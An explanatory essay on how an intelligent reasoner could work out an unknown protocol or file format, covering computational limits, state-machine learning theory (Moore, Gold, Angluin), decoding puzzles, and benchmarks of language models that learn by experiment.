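Intelligent systems save time mainly by storing results and reusing them. A child who has memorised the multiplication table no longer works out each product by repeated addition. The essay treats built-in knowledge the same way. If a designer gave a reasoner ideas suited to discovering gravity, the reasoner would find gravity quickly, but only because the designer had already done much of the work.

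One reader objected that human DNA holds less than a gigabyte, so people can't be born with a very large head start. The author found the figure surprisingly low, but suspected that the cells and bodies that turn DNA into a person also contribute information.

The argument that the search needs some minimum amount of computation is convincing, but it gives little indication of how large that minimum is. The author acknowledges in a footnote that the time needed to discover gravity might grow only in proportion to the amount of data. Another reader pointed out that multiplication also has a speed limit, but he would not bet on all of humanity to beat a ZX81, a cheap home computer from 1981, in a multiplication contest. Readers also mentioned AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. The author replied in a related discussion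 that millions of practice games take a lot of processing, which is true, but a computer can play them quickly.

More computers speed up independent tasks, such as testing keys, but not steps that have to wait for earlier results. This limit would matter to a reasoner with a deadline, but the reasoner in the strangers' case has none, so the need to work in sequence does not explain why it fails.

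### The cost of applying known physics

A reasoner that knows the laws of physics still has to apply them. titotal has described how much computation this takes in his own field, computational physics. His example is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have, which determines the colour of an LED.

In principle, one equation gives the answer, but every electron affects every other, so a calculation cannot treat them separately. It has to store a number for every possible arrangement of all the electrons. With ten positions in each of three dimensions, one electron has 10^3 possible places, and N electrons have 10^(3N) arrangements. The 28 electrons in one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, therefore require 10^84 numbers, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. 1,000 electrons would require 10^3,000 numbers.

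Physicists avoid this by calculating the density of electrons at each point, which takes only 1,000 numbers on the same grid, however many electrons there are. But they then have to approximate how electrons affect one another. titotal compares a fast approximation called LDA with a more accurate one called GW. With ten times as many electrons, LDA takes about 1,000 times as long and GW about 10,000 times as long. If LDA takes a minute for 100 electrons on a 128-core computer, the approximate times are as follows.

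| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

LDA often gives less than half the true band gap. The best version of GW in his comparison is much more accurate, but is still off by 7 percent for calcium oxide, 8 percent for diamond and 11 percent for zinc oxide. He concludes that no method available at the time could guarantee 1 percent accuracy for any material.

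A superintelligence might find better approximations. titotal does not rule this out, but he says the accuracy achievable with a given amount of computation is a mathematical question, and nobody knows the answer. He also thinks quantum computers may help. About 280 error-free quantum bits could in principle hold the state that takes 10^84 ordinary numbers to describe, although preparing the right state and reading out the answer can still be hard.

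These computational demands rule out inferring a protocol by simulating its makers from the laws of physics. Even 28 electrons are too many to treat exactly, and a committee of engineers contains vastly more. Cruder models of people need much less computation, but many different models could fit the same evidence. In titotal's picture of a brain as 100 billion switches, 2^1,000,000,000 possible brains match a known one on all but a given 1 percent of the switches. A model of the makers could therefore fit everything the reasoner knows about them and still predict the wrong port number.

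### What heuristics save

As Gyges noted, engineers do not design processors by trying every arrangement of transistors. They use heuristics, which usually find a good answer but do not guarantee the best one. For the travelling salesman problem, heuristics can find routes through millions of cities that are probably within 2 or 3 percent of the shortest. A superintelligence would presumably have better heuristics than people do, so we can infer little about what it could achieve from the amount of computation a blind search would need.

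In a related LessWrong discussion, one participant argued that AI systems will find good solutions very efficiently but will still need experiments, because perfect simulations would take too much computation. Another replied that a capable system can choose plans that avoid the hard problems, and can prepare backups in case something fails.

This reply works well for a reasoner designing its own network, because the reasoner can leave spare capacity if it can't calculate exactly how traffic will behave under load. But a reasoner trying to join the strangers' network can't avoid a field just because its value is hard to work out.

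How much computation heuristics save depends largely on whether a partly correct answer looks better than a wrong one. The TCP checksum, for example, covers the two IP addresses as well as the segment. Suppose a reasoner with recorded traffic guesses that the checksum covers only the segment. The values it computes will be wrong, but by the same amount (in the checksum's own arithmetic) for all segments of the same length sent in the same direction between the same two computers. A constant error strongly suggests that the method is right and that some fixed quantity is missing. The reasoner could then try adding the addresses, which are in the IP header of the same packets.

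The agent could also test each new guess with little computation. An unrelated rule would match a 16-bit checksum by chance in about one of every 65,536 segments, so a few segments are enough to reject nearly all wrong rules. If the agent has a recording, heuristics could therefore remove most of the computation needed to work out a header. They would not help with encrypted contents, because a nearly correct key looks no better than any other wrong key. The protocol's state machine can also be very hard to work out from recorded examples alone, though this is often much easier if the agent can send its own messages.

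## What experiments reveal that watching cannot

Programmers who need to read an undocumented file format rarely work from the file alone. The sceptic in the LessWrong argument about decoding images described how they usually decode a saved game when they have the game itself. They set something in the game to a known value and save, then change only that value, save again, and compare the two files.

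Suppose a player has 255 coins in one saved game and 256 in another, and the files differ only in two neighbouring bytes, which change from 255 and 0 to 0 and 1. This comparison shows where the game stores the coin count, that the count takes up at least two bytes, and that the less significant byte comes first. A thousand saved games from other players might contain the same information, but a programmer would have to find the coin count among everything else that differed between players.

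Programmers also work in the opposite direction, by editing the file and loading it into the game. An error message about an invalid length suggests that the edited byte is part of a length, and one about a negative time suggests a date or a duration. If the game rejects the file after every edit, the format probably uses encryption or a checksum. To decode a camera's undocumented format, programmers photograph a white wall, a red wall and a checkerboard, then look for those patterns in the data.

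### Structure and meaning

The sceptic contrasted the saved game with a megabyte of telemetry, the measurements that a machine transmits about itself. A reasoner with only this file might find that it compresses better when one four-byte number in every 20 bytes is replaced by its difference from the number 20 bytes earlier. That is good evidence that the file consists of 20-byte records, each containing a four-byte quantity that changes slowly. But the file does not show whether that quantity is a temperature, an altitude or a voltage, just as the file of pressure readings did not show its units.

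The sceptic said that more data would not generally help a reasoner that cannot influence what it receives. He allowed an exception for partly self-describing data, such as formats in which a number gives the length of what follows.

A file's meaning is a connection between the file and something outside it, so a watcher who can see both may find it without experimenting. If someone films an aircraft while recording its telemetry, a number that rises whenever the aircraft climbs is probably the altitude. But the watcher has to wait for the aircraft to climb, and cannot separate things that always change together. Air pressure and temperature both usually fall during a climb, so the watcher might not be able to tell which of two falling numbers is the temperature. An experimenter could find out in a minute by warming the thermometer and seeing which number rises.

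Experiments don't always supply meaning either. The sceptic mentioned formats where, even after testing, people know only that a certain byte must have a certain value, such as 203, but not why. Conversely, a player knows what a saved game is for without knowing any of its bytes. For much of the strangers' network, structure would be enough. A reasoner that knew a packet must have 6 in a certain place could send its message without knowing that 6 stands for TCP, though it would still need to know which address belongs to the right computer.

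### Machines that an experiment cannot tell apart

In 1956, the mathematician Edward Moore studied what someone can learn about a state machine by choosing its inputs and recording its outputs, without opening it. He proved that if nothing limits what the machine might be, no finite experiment can identify it with certainty, because there is always a different machine that would have given exactly the same outputs.

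Suppose the longest sequence in the experiment has 1,000 inputs. A second machine could contain a counter, behave exactly like the first for 1,000 inputs, and do something else on the 1,001st. A practical example is a server with a backdoor that opens only after a long, unusual series of messages.

An experimenter who knows that a machine has at most n states can, in principle, determine its behavior with certainty. If two such machines differ at all, they give different outputs for some sequence of fewer than 2n inputs, so it is enough to test every sequence of 2n − 1 inputs. For the eleven states of a TCP connection, that is 21 inputs. But with ten kinds of input, there are 10^21 such sequences, far too many to try.

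Moore also described machines in which one experiment destroys the evidence that another would need. For instance, a device might have a hidden setting, which is A, B or C. Pressing its left button lights a lamp only if the setting is C, and pressing its right button lights the lamp only if the setting is B. Either press then erases the setting. Any two settings can be told apart, since the left button separates C from the other two and the right button separates B from the other two. But if the setting is A, someone with only one device can never be sure of it, because either press leaves two possibilities and erases the setting needed to choose between them. With a second device with the same setting, or a way to restore the setting on the first, they could try both buttons and identify it.

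An experimenter therefore benefits greatly from being able to start again. Most network software allows this, because closing a connection and opening a new one usually returns the other computer to its starting state. A system that blocks a sender after a few failed attempts is harder to reset this way.

### The smallest machine that fits a recording

A reasoner that can only watch has to find a state machine that fits the traffic it has recorded. Some machine always fits, because a large enough one can store the whole recording. The reasoner would therefore look for the smallest machine that fits, for much the same reason that Solomonoff induction favours short programs.

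In 1978, E. Mark Gold studied the problem of deciding whether any machine with at most k states agrees with a given set of data. *minimum inferred finite state automaton* (2016) states this problem in terms of a black box, where the data are a list of input sequences, each with the last output the box gave.

Gold proved the problem NP-complete. This means that a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, including the yes-or-no form of the travelling salesman problem. *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples* (Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf, 2022) points out that Gold's proof was for machines that produce outputs, and that some later adaptations to machines that only accept or reject a sequence of two kinds of input contained errors. The paper gives a replacement proof that shows where the difficulty comes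 from.

The proof starts from a logic puzzle with n variables, each true or false, and m conditions. Each condition lists some of the variables and requires either that at least one be true or that at least one be false. Lingg and colleagues turn the puzzle into a list of accepted and rejected sequences made from two inputs, a and b, and ask for a machine with k = n + m states.

1. The machine must accept the empty sequence and a sequence of k a's, but reject every shorter run of a's. With only k states, this forces the states into a ring, with each a moving the machine one step round it.
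2. Of the states in the ring, m stand for the conditions and n for the variables. Rejected examples rule out nearly every place to which b could lead from a condition's state. Only the variables that the condition lists remain.
3. Further examples fix what happens after a second b. The machine must accept if the condition demands a true variable, and reject if it demands a false one.

The machine must therefore match each condition to a variable that satisfies it, and no variable can be both true and false. A machine with k states can fit the examples if and only if the puzzle has a solution, and such puzzles can be extremely hard to solve.

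The problem is hard because the examples never show where b leads. Someone with access to the black box could find out by putting it in a condition's state, sending b, and counting how many a's it takes before the box accepts. This requires at most k short sequences for each condition and no puzzle-solving.

A watcher who accepts a fairly small machine instead of the smallest still faces a hard problem. According to Lingg and colleagues, Pitt and Warmuth showed in 1993 that no fast method can guarantee finding a machine whose size is within any polynomial factor of the smallest, assuming that NP-complete problems have no fast solution. The problem is also hard when the data come from one continuous recording that shows the output at every step. It becomes easy if the data include the result for every input sequence up to a sufficient length, but hard again if a small fixed fraction of those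 results is missing.

These worst-case results would not limit a reasoner with unlimited computation, and many real protocols are probably much easier to infer, since engineers had to keep the state machines simple enough to understand. A more basic problem, even with unlimited computation, is that well-behaved computers rarely do anything unusual. If no computer in the recording ever acknowledged a wrong number, the recording contains no example of how the other side reacts.

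### Learning a machine by asking

In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) summarises her 1987 method for learning a state machine efficiently with two kinds of query. In a membership query, the learner chooses a sequence of inputs and finds out whether the machine accepts it. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete model and finds out whether it is right. If the model is wrong, the learner also receives a counterexample, a sequence for which the model and the machine give different results.

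A toy machine for opening a connection shows how the method works. It has three states and two inputs, S (a request to connect) and A (an acknowledgment).

| State | After S | After A |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Half-open | Closed |
| Half-open | Half-open | Open |
| Open | Closed | Open |

The learner knows only that the inputs are S and A. It can reset the machine, send a sequence, and check whether the connection is open. It records the results in a table, as described in *Learning Automata* (2024), course notes adapted from Angluin's paper.

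1. The learner sends nothing, then S, then A. The answers are no, no and no.
2. All three sequences look alike, so the simplest model has one state and the connection never opens. An equivalence query shows that this is wrong and returns the counterexample SA, which opens the connection.
3. The learner adds S and SA to its list of sequences that may lead to different states, and tries each with one more input. SS gives no, SAS gives no, and SAA gives yes.
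4. The table now contains a conflict. Sending nothing and sending S both give no, but a further A gives no in one case and yes in the other. The two sequences must lead to different states, so the learner adds a column for what happens after a further A.
5. Most of that column follows from earlier answers. Four new queries complete it: AA gives no, SSA gives yes, SASA gives no, and SAAA gives yes.

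| Sequence | Open now? | Open after a further A? | What the learner concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | A state (closed) |
| S | No | Yes | A state (half-open) |
| SA | Yes | Yes | A state (open) |
| A | No | No | Same state as after nothing |
| SS | No | Yes | Same state as after S |
| SAS | No | No | Same state as after nothing |
| SAA | Yes | Yes | Same state as after SA |

The answers form three different patterns, so the new model has three states. The rows of the table show where each input leads. A second equivalence query confirms the model. The learner has used ten membership queries and two equivalence queries, without having to search through possible machines.

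Each wrong model leads to at least one new state, so the number of equivalence queries cannot exceed the number of states. The worked example in *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of Oxford lecture notes, uses a four-state machine that accepts a sequence when its number of b's leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 4. The sequence bbb refutes first a one-state model and then a two-state model.

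The Oxford notes use a variant that finds the useful part of each counterexample by repeated halving. For a machine with m states and s kinds of input, it takes at most m²(1 + s) + m log2 n membership queries, where n is the length of the longest counterexample. With eleven states, ten kinds of input and counterexamples of up to 16 inputs, that is at most 1,375 queries, compared with 10^21 for trying every sequence of 21 inputs.

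Nearly all of this saving depends on the counterexamples. A lock that opens only for one sequence of 16 binary digits is a machine with 18 states. Moore's hidden entrance is a lock of this kind. If the learner proposes that the lock never opens, the counterexample is the combination. Angluin proves that if equivalence queries return only yes or no, a learner can need 2^16 − 1 = 65,535 queries, whatever method it uses. Real systems don't come with a source of counterexamples.

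Angluin suggests random testing as a substitute. If a model correctly predicts 299 randomly drawn cases in a row, one can be 95 percent confident that it is wrong on less than 1 percent of cases drawn the same way. This is usually good enough for predicting ordinary behaviour, but random tests would almost never find the combination of a lock.

### Models of real TCP software

Researchers have applied Angluin's approach to working network software. *Combining Model Learning and Model Checking to Analyze TCP Implementations* (2016) describes how researchers learned models of TCP in Linux, Windows and FreeBSD by sending packets and recording the responses. They used the models to examine what could happen when, for example, a Linux client communicates with a Windows server, and found several violations of the TCP standard. The paper also reports that earlier work on TLS, the encryption protocol,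 had used model learning to find new security flaws in three implementations.

The learner chose abstract inputs, and a separate program translated each one into a real packet with suitable numbers, then translated the response back. Janssen explains in *Learning and model checking real world TCP implementations* that this is necessary because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of parameters in a message. The sequence and acknowledgment numbers in a TCP header alone have 2^64 combinations, while existing learning methods work well only with small input sets, for example fewer than 100 inputs.

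The 2016 paper illustrates the translation with a simple login system. There are a vast number of possible passwords, but the system's behaviour depends only on whether a password matches the first one it received. The translator therefore lets the learner choose between two inputs, a correct password and an incorrect one, and fills in the characters itself.

The researchers had to restrict TCP further before they could treat it as a state machine:

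- Each packet carried at most one byte of data, and the learner used only the most interesting combinations of flags.
- The software accepted one connection at a time and the learner ignored repeated packets, because TCP's behaviour otherwise depends on timing and on other connections.
- The program that captured responses sometimes missed one, so the researchers repeated each observation three times.
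- Linux sometimes merged new data with data it had already sent, so they could learn a model of it only by leaving out the command to send data.

For other software, the number of queries is rarely an obstacle. A learner can often send millions within minutes, and the best tools have learned machines with tens of thousands of states. TCP is slower because silence is also a possible response, and the learner has to wait to confirm it.

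These results are strong evidence that experiments can recover a protocol's behaviour, including behaviour that its own standard forbids. They are weaker evidence about the strangers' network, because people who knew TCP wrote the translator and based it partly on the published specifications. Those people supplied the header format, the meaning of the flags and the rule for choosing a valid acknowledgment number, and left the learner to discover the order of events. Some methods learn some of the rules for numbers by themselves, but they are very resource-intensive.

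The 2016 paper also acknowledges the limit that Moore identified, that a model can agree with every observation so far and still turn out to be wrong tomorrow.

### Why feedback matters more than the number of possibilities

Suppose a system requires a 16-bit code and all 65,536 possibilities are equally likely. The number of tries a reasoner needs depends almost entirely on what it learns from each wrong try.

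| What the system reveals after a wrong code | Tries needed |
|---|---|
| Only that the code is wrong | About 32,768 on average |
| Whether the first byte is right | About 256 on average |
| Whether the right code is higher or lower | 16 to determine the code |
| The right code | 1 |

In the top row, each failure eliminates one code. Before the first try, the reasoner is almost certain that it will fail, so the expected information in the answer is less than 0.0003 bits. A higher-or-lower answer can eliminate half of the remaining codes, which provides one bit.

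Lengthening the code from 16 to 32 bits raises the number of questions from 16 to 32 for the higher-or-lower system, but for the system that only rejects wrong guesses, it raises the average number of tries from 32,768 to about two billion. Finding a 64-bit code with higher-or-lower answers takes 64 questions, fewer than the roughly 128 tries needed on average to find an 8-bit code without them.

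The same effect would determine whether a reasoner could get into the strangers' network by trial and error. If it knew everything except the four unknowns counted earlier, and had narrowed the order of the header fields to 17,280 possibilities, about 2 × 10^16 combinations would remain. If the network did not reply until all four were right, the reasoner would need about 10^16 tries on average, which would take about 300 years at a million packets a second.

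Suppose the strangers' computers report errors as Internet computers should. Under Braden's rules, a computer should send an error report if a packet specifies a transport protocol that it doesn't support, and TCP replies with a reset if no program is using the port. The reasoner would then need to guess only the Ethernet type code and the field order together to get a response. There are 1.1 billion combinations, so it would succeed after about ten minutes on average. It could then find the protocol number and the port separately, in roughly 33,000 further tries. The response would also confirm the order of the fields, because it would be in the correct format.

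Many network administrators configure their networks to drop unexpected packets without replying, partly to keep strangers from getting this kind of feedback. On such a network, the reasoner would again need 300 years unless it could listen to traffic. A single recorded packet from another computer could contain all four missing items, so passive observation can work better than experiment when the target gives poor feedback.

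### How few experiments could be enough

If each experiment has r possible outcomes, identifying one of N equally likely designs with certainty takes at least log N / log r experiments. No amount of intelligence can reduce this minimum. The 68.8 bits still unknown about the strangers' network require at least 69 yes-or-no answers, or nine replies if each reply can take 256 forms.

Reaching that minimum takes experiments that divide the remaining designs evenly, and intelligence helps most in finding them. Angluin describes a strategy based on majority vote. The learner starts with a list of N possible models. It combines the majority prediction for each input into one composite model, which it submits as an equivalence query. If a counterexample comes back, at least half of the models on the list were wrong about that input, and the learner can delete them. It needs at most about log2 N queries.

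The four unknowns allow 5 × 10^20 designs, so this would take about 69 queries, but a learner that kept an explicit list of the designs would have to consult all of them to make one prediction. Angluin says that such a list is infeasible in most fields, although for some kinds of logical formula a simple procedure gives the same result without one. A more capable reasoner could presumably find such shortcuts more often, and so need fewer experiments because it computes more between them.

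For other systems, no strategy does much better than trying every possibility. Angluin presents an artificial family of N possible targets in which finding the right one takes N − 1 queries in the worst case, because each answer eliminates at most one target. This holds even if the learner may use six kinds of query, five of which can return counterexamples. Similarly, with a randomly set combination lock, even a superintelligence would have no reason to try one untested combination before another.

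A reasoner can still reduce the number of guesses if the combination isn't random. When a system only accepts or rejects, the best plan is to try the most probable codes first, so better indirect evidence means fewer experiments. For example, knowing the habits of the people who assigned the Internet's early port numbers narrows the candidates for the mail port from 65,536 to 128 and cuts the average search from about 32,768 tries to about 64.

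The saving matters most when the target allows only a few attempts. If the strangers' mail computer blocked any sender after three wrong ports, a reasoner with no knowledge of those habits would find the right port about once in 22,000 cases, while one that knew them would find it about once in 43.

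## How people and AI systems do when given an unknown system

The argument on LessWrong about decoding unknown files led to practical tests. In June 2022, a user posted a binary file with a story in which a friend at NASA emails the reader the file, which may have come from aliens. Readers had two weeks to describe the process that generated the file, ideally by writing a short program that reproduced it. They could work together but couldn't question the source, so they were limited to passive observation. They solved the puzzle in two days.

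### A list of numbers

The file was 16,760 bytes long. One reader found that every eighth byte had one of only four values, which suggested that the data came in eight-byte blocks. A double-precision floating-point number, a standard format for storing fractions, takes up eight bytes. Reading the file in this format gave 2,095 numbers, all between −4 and 4.2, and the first few had only one or two decimal places. A wrong format would almost never produce such round numbers, so the readers had good reason to think this one was right.

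The program behind the file worked as follows:

1. Start with the list 1.3, 2.1, −0.5 and read it from the beginning.
2. If the next two numbers, a and b, are both between −2 and 2, add a × b + 1, a − b and b − a to the end of the list, and move forward two places.
3. Otherwise, add half of the next number to the end of the list and move forward one place.

It took 1,000 such steps. In the first, 2.1 was out of range, so the program halved 1.3 and added 0.65. In the second, it halved 2.1 and added 1.05. The next two numbers, −0.5 and 0.65, were in range and gave 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15.

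The setter expected the puzzle to be fairly tricky because later numbers are calculated from ones hundreds of places earlier. One reader found these links by comparing every pair of numbers and marking the pairs with simple ratios. The marks formed lines, and one line suggested that numbers depended on others about 73 percent as far into the file. The reader who finished the puzzle noticed that some early numbers were half of an earlier one, then worked out the remaining rules by trying combinations. The resulting program reproduced the file exactly in fewer than twenty lines, whereas zip compression had only reduced the file to 59 percent of its size.

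The solution still differed from the setter's program in one detail, which was that the setter's program would treat a number that was exactly 2 as out of range, while the solver's would treat it as in range. This difference never affected the file, so analyzing the file could not have revealed which rule the setter had used. Running the setter's program with a 2 in the starting list would have revealed it immediately.

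The setter counted the result as a point in favour of intelligence, but conceded that the puzzle had been too easy. The file contained every number the process had produced, instead of a few measurements from a larger system, so readers could check a partial solution. Someone who had found only the halving rule, which accounts for 454 of the numbers, already had strong evidence that it was correct.

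The number format was also a human convention that the solvers already knew. Real aliens would have no reason to use it, and the setter suspected that the story had led some readers to dismiss the correct format.

A short program can be much harder to find than this one. The program behind *Challenge*, the follow-up puzzle, is similar in length and complexity and takes nearly ten minutes to run. The setter wrote, "I'd be shocked if anyone solved this one," and thought the first puzzle had been easy because each number was a simple function of two earlier ones.

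### A picture in an invented format

The sceptic in the argument about decoding images also made a test file of about a megabyte and designed a transmission format for it, with a signal at the start to synchronize clocks, a header and error checks. This makes it the closest of these puzzles to a network protocol.

One reader worked out most of the format by studying the file's statistics:

- The first 78 binary digits were an opening signal.
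- The rest came in groups of seven digits, six of data and one parity digit, which makes the number of 1s in the group even (or odd) so that a receiver can detect errors.
- The first 37 groups used odd parity and all the others used even parity.
- The next 50 groups were a header.
- The remaining groups were a picture, with four groups, or 24 digits of data, for each cell.
- Each cell recorded only one colour, as the sensors in most digital cameras do.

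At first the reader mistook the parity digit for the sign of a number, then corrected this by looking at how neighbouring groups were related. The reader also recovered the formula the sceptic had used to add noise, which multiplied the original brightness by 65,793 and added a random whole number from 0 to 1,676. The picture was a stock photograph of a piece of bismuth.

The sceptic hadn't expected anyone to recognize a picture while still using the wrong group size, and said the hard part was over once someone could. The optimist in the earlier argument had relied on the same advantage, that a partly correct decoding of a picture looks partly like a picture.

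The reader had much less success with the header, and set it aside after failing to find the picture's width and height there. The sceptic had thought of the header as holding the message's source and destination. With only one message to study, the reader could not see which digits changed with the sender or the receiver. A second message to a different destination might have revealed the address field at once. A reasoner that only wanted to send another message to the same destination could perhaps have copied the header without understanding it.

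The same file also bears on the optimist's claim that the shortest description of a picture would contain a model of the objects in it. The reader estimated that an exact description of the file's main section would take about 742,000 bytes, of which 465,000 would describe the noise. The remaining 277,000 came from a general-purpose compression program that had no model of the bismuth. The reader thought a three-dimensional model might save more bytes than it took up if there were dozens of photographs of the same piece, but not for a single picture. This makes a single image look like a poor source of knowledge about three-dimensional objects, though the optimist's claim could still hold for an ideal reasoner, which might find a better model.

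In May 2023, a European spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a simulated alien message by radio as part of an art project called A Sign in Space. An online community of 5,000 people extracted the message from the raw signal in ten days, but it took a year before a father and daughter worked out what it meant, according to a European Space Agency report quoted on Slashdot. The message was a pattern of white dots representing five amino acids. Its senders were human and presumably wanted people to understand it, and the solvers already knew what amino acids were.

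### Language models that watch and language models that ask

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) points out that many tests of whether such models can infer a hidden rule give them a fixed set of evidence. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) compared fixed evidence with evidence the model had requested itself, to find out how much the source of the evidence matters.

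The experiments used three kinds of black box. The first contained a short program that turned a list of whole numbers into a single number. The second contained a rule for forming strings of letters, such as some number of A's followed by the same number of B's. The third contained an equation for how much a buyer values different combinations of goods. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and a second version of GPT-4o graded the first one's descriptions of the programs and string rules.

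In the passive condition, GPT-4o received between 2 and 100 randomly chosen examples. It stopped improving after about ten. For comparison, the researchers gave the same examples to Bayesian programs, which kept improving as the examples accumulated, so the later examples did contain useful information that GPT-4o failed to extract. (The Bayesian programs had an advantage, since researchers had designed them for these particular types of problem.)

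In the active condition, GPT-4o started with ten random examples and was then allowed up to 50 queries of its own. Its answers improved significantly on all three kinds of black box. In one case, the hidden rule produced some number of A's, the same number of B's and twice as many C's. The model's first hypothesis allowed the numbers of A's and B's to differ. It tested strings with unequal numbers and corrected the hypothesis when the black box rejected them.

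The researchers tested whether GPT-4o's queries produced more informative data than random examples did by giving the results to other learners, and to GPT-4o itself, as fixed evidence. The Bayesian programs did not consistently learn more from these results than from random examples. GPT-4o did worse when given the results than when it had made the queries itself. Another model, Llama 3.3, did about as well with GPT-4o's results as with random examples, or slightly better, but did best with its own queries.

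GPT-4o therefore seems to have benefited partly from having to state a hypothesis and test it. An ideal reasoner would not gain this benefit, because it would draw every available conclusion from a set of results no matter who had chosen the queries. This part of GPT-4o's improvement made up for weak reasoning, so it is not evidence that experiments are necessary.

The two most common mistakes were inventing needlessly complicated rules and ignoring some of the examples. Of 20 failures on the program task that people examined, 17 involved overcomplicated rules, while 16 of 20 failures on the equation task involved ignored examples. Asking the model to analyse its evidence before querying further improved its average scores by 7 points on programs, 11 on string rules and 3 on equations.

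### Choosing the right experiment

Newer models are much better at drawing conclusions from good evidence, but many still have trouble obtaining it. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on simulated systems whose variables had random strings for names, so that the models couldn't use anything they had read. Each model had to find out which variables directly affected an outcome and how strongly. It had a limited budget for observing the system and for running experiments that set some of the variables to chosen values. Experiments used more of the budget than observations did.

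The task is difficult because a variable can affect the outcome indirectly. Suppose that raising X by 1 raises Z by 2 and the outcome by 6. X may act on the outcome directly or only through Z. An experimenter can find out by changing X while holding Z fixed, which Liu and colleagues call a controlled experiment. If the outcome stays the same, X has no direct effect.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-tier model from Anthropic, received ready-made results for 15 systems. It identified exactly the right set of direct causes in 14 of them when the results came from controlled experiments, but in only 9 when the experiments had left the other variables free to change.

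The uncontrolled results were harder to interpret, but they may still have contained enough information. For example, if one experiment shows that raising X by 1 raises Z by 2 and the outcome by 6, and a separate experiment shows that raising Z by 1 raises the outcome by 3, then X's effect through Z is 2 × 3 = 6. This is X's whole effect, so X has no direct effect on the outcome. All effects in these simulations add up, so a strong reasoner with enough data and an experiment on every variable could do the same calculation for an entire system. Some of the model's five additional failures may therefore have come from weak analysis instead of missing information.

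In 3,779 scored attempts where models had to choose their own experiments, Liu and colleagues trace 94.5 percent of the errors to models reaching a conclusion before they had adequate evidence for it. For example, a model might never have tested a variable, or might have tested it without holding the others fixed.

| What the researchers changed | Exactly right answers before | Exactly right answers after |
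|---|---|---|
| Made the budget 125 times larger | 17% | 78% |
| Limited how much data the model could buy at once | 21% | 64% |

The larger budget mostly led to more of the same kind of testing. Even with the largest budget, only 15 percent of attempts included a controlled experiment. Limiting the size of each purchase raised the share of attempts that included one from 22 to 73 percent. A standard statistical procedure that tests every candidate with a controlled experiment got 299 of 300 trials exactly right on the normal budget, so the task mainly requires knowing which comparison to make, rather than a lot of money or brilliance.

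Some models run controlled experiments without being told to. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model at its release in September 2026, got every answer exactly right on a set of 15 systems. Three other models ran experiments only after the researchers gave them written instructions, and their accuracy was then 87, 73 and 40 percent. Some correct answers were at least partly luck. The two weakest models on one set named exactly the right causes in 13 and 33 percent of cases, although they had settled only 2 and 5 percent of the possible causes.

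Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, also found that a conventional method did better than language models. The researchers asked for the complete network of causes, and scored each answer by how many of its arrows were right and how many of the real arrows it included. An established algorithm with a simple rule for choosing experiments scored 42.7 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9. Random networks scored 23.6, so GPT-5.4 did no better than guessing. Deb and colleagues say the test still needs calibration, partly because random answers score so well on it. The comparison did not include GPT-6 Astra.

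A reasoner experimenting on the strangers' network would also have to change one thing at a time, as programmers do with saved games. It could work out this method by reasoning alone, without having seen the network before.

### Learning the rules of unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games from the ARC Prize organization, tests how efficiently a player can learn by acting. The games come without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning, then carry out a plan.

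Unlike many tests, ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions an AI system needs as well as how many problems it solves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the organization tested about 500 members of the public and counted the actions each took. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A player that wins by trying everything will use many more. Since each action is a small experiment, comparing a player with the baseline indicates how much experience it needs before it understands a game.

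A model's results depend heavily on its harness, the software that connects the model to the game and determines what the model can remember from one move to the next. ARC Prize uses two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and preserves only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier internal reasoning and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's scores in September 2026 varied with the harness and how much reasoning its settings allowed.

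| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent with the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widespread comparison of that score with Astra's 99.9 percent, because the two came from different harnesses. With the same harness, the improvement is from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still very large.

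OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that Sol did about three times as well with two memory settings enabled, one that retained its reasoning and one that condensed long conversations. With OpenAI's harness, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

Both of ARC Prize's harnesses give the model the information it needs to solve each game, so the gap between 62.7 and 99.9 percent probably depends mostly on whether the model can still use its earlier conclusions. A model that loses its reasoning between moves may have to work out the same rule again or rely on incomplete notes. A low score can therefore underestimate how well a model infers rules. A reasoner with unlimited computation and perfect memory would not have this problem.

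With the Provider Adapter harness and the maximum setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had predicted that AI systems would need much more exploration than people even when they won. It now reports that once leading models understand a game, they generally play it about as efficiently as people.

Astra's notes partly show how it did this. It recorded object positions, the effects of the controls and its planned moves in a shorthand it invented for each game. In a separate test where it could also run its own code, it wrote a program to find paths through a maze, then added rules for combat and guard movements. It used another program to compare its predictions with what happened in the game.

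In November 2026, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that a newer OpenAI model was the first to reach 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3. The earlier Astra had already reached 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter but only 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, so the size of the advance depends on which harness the newer model used.

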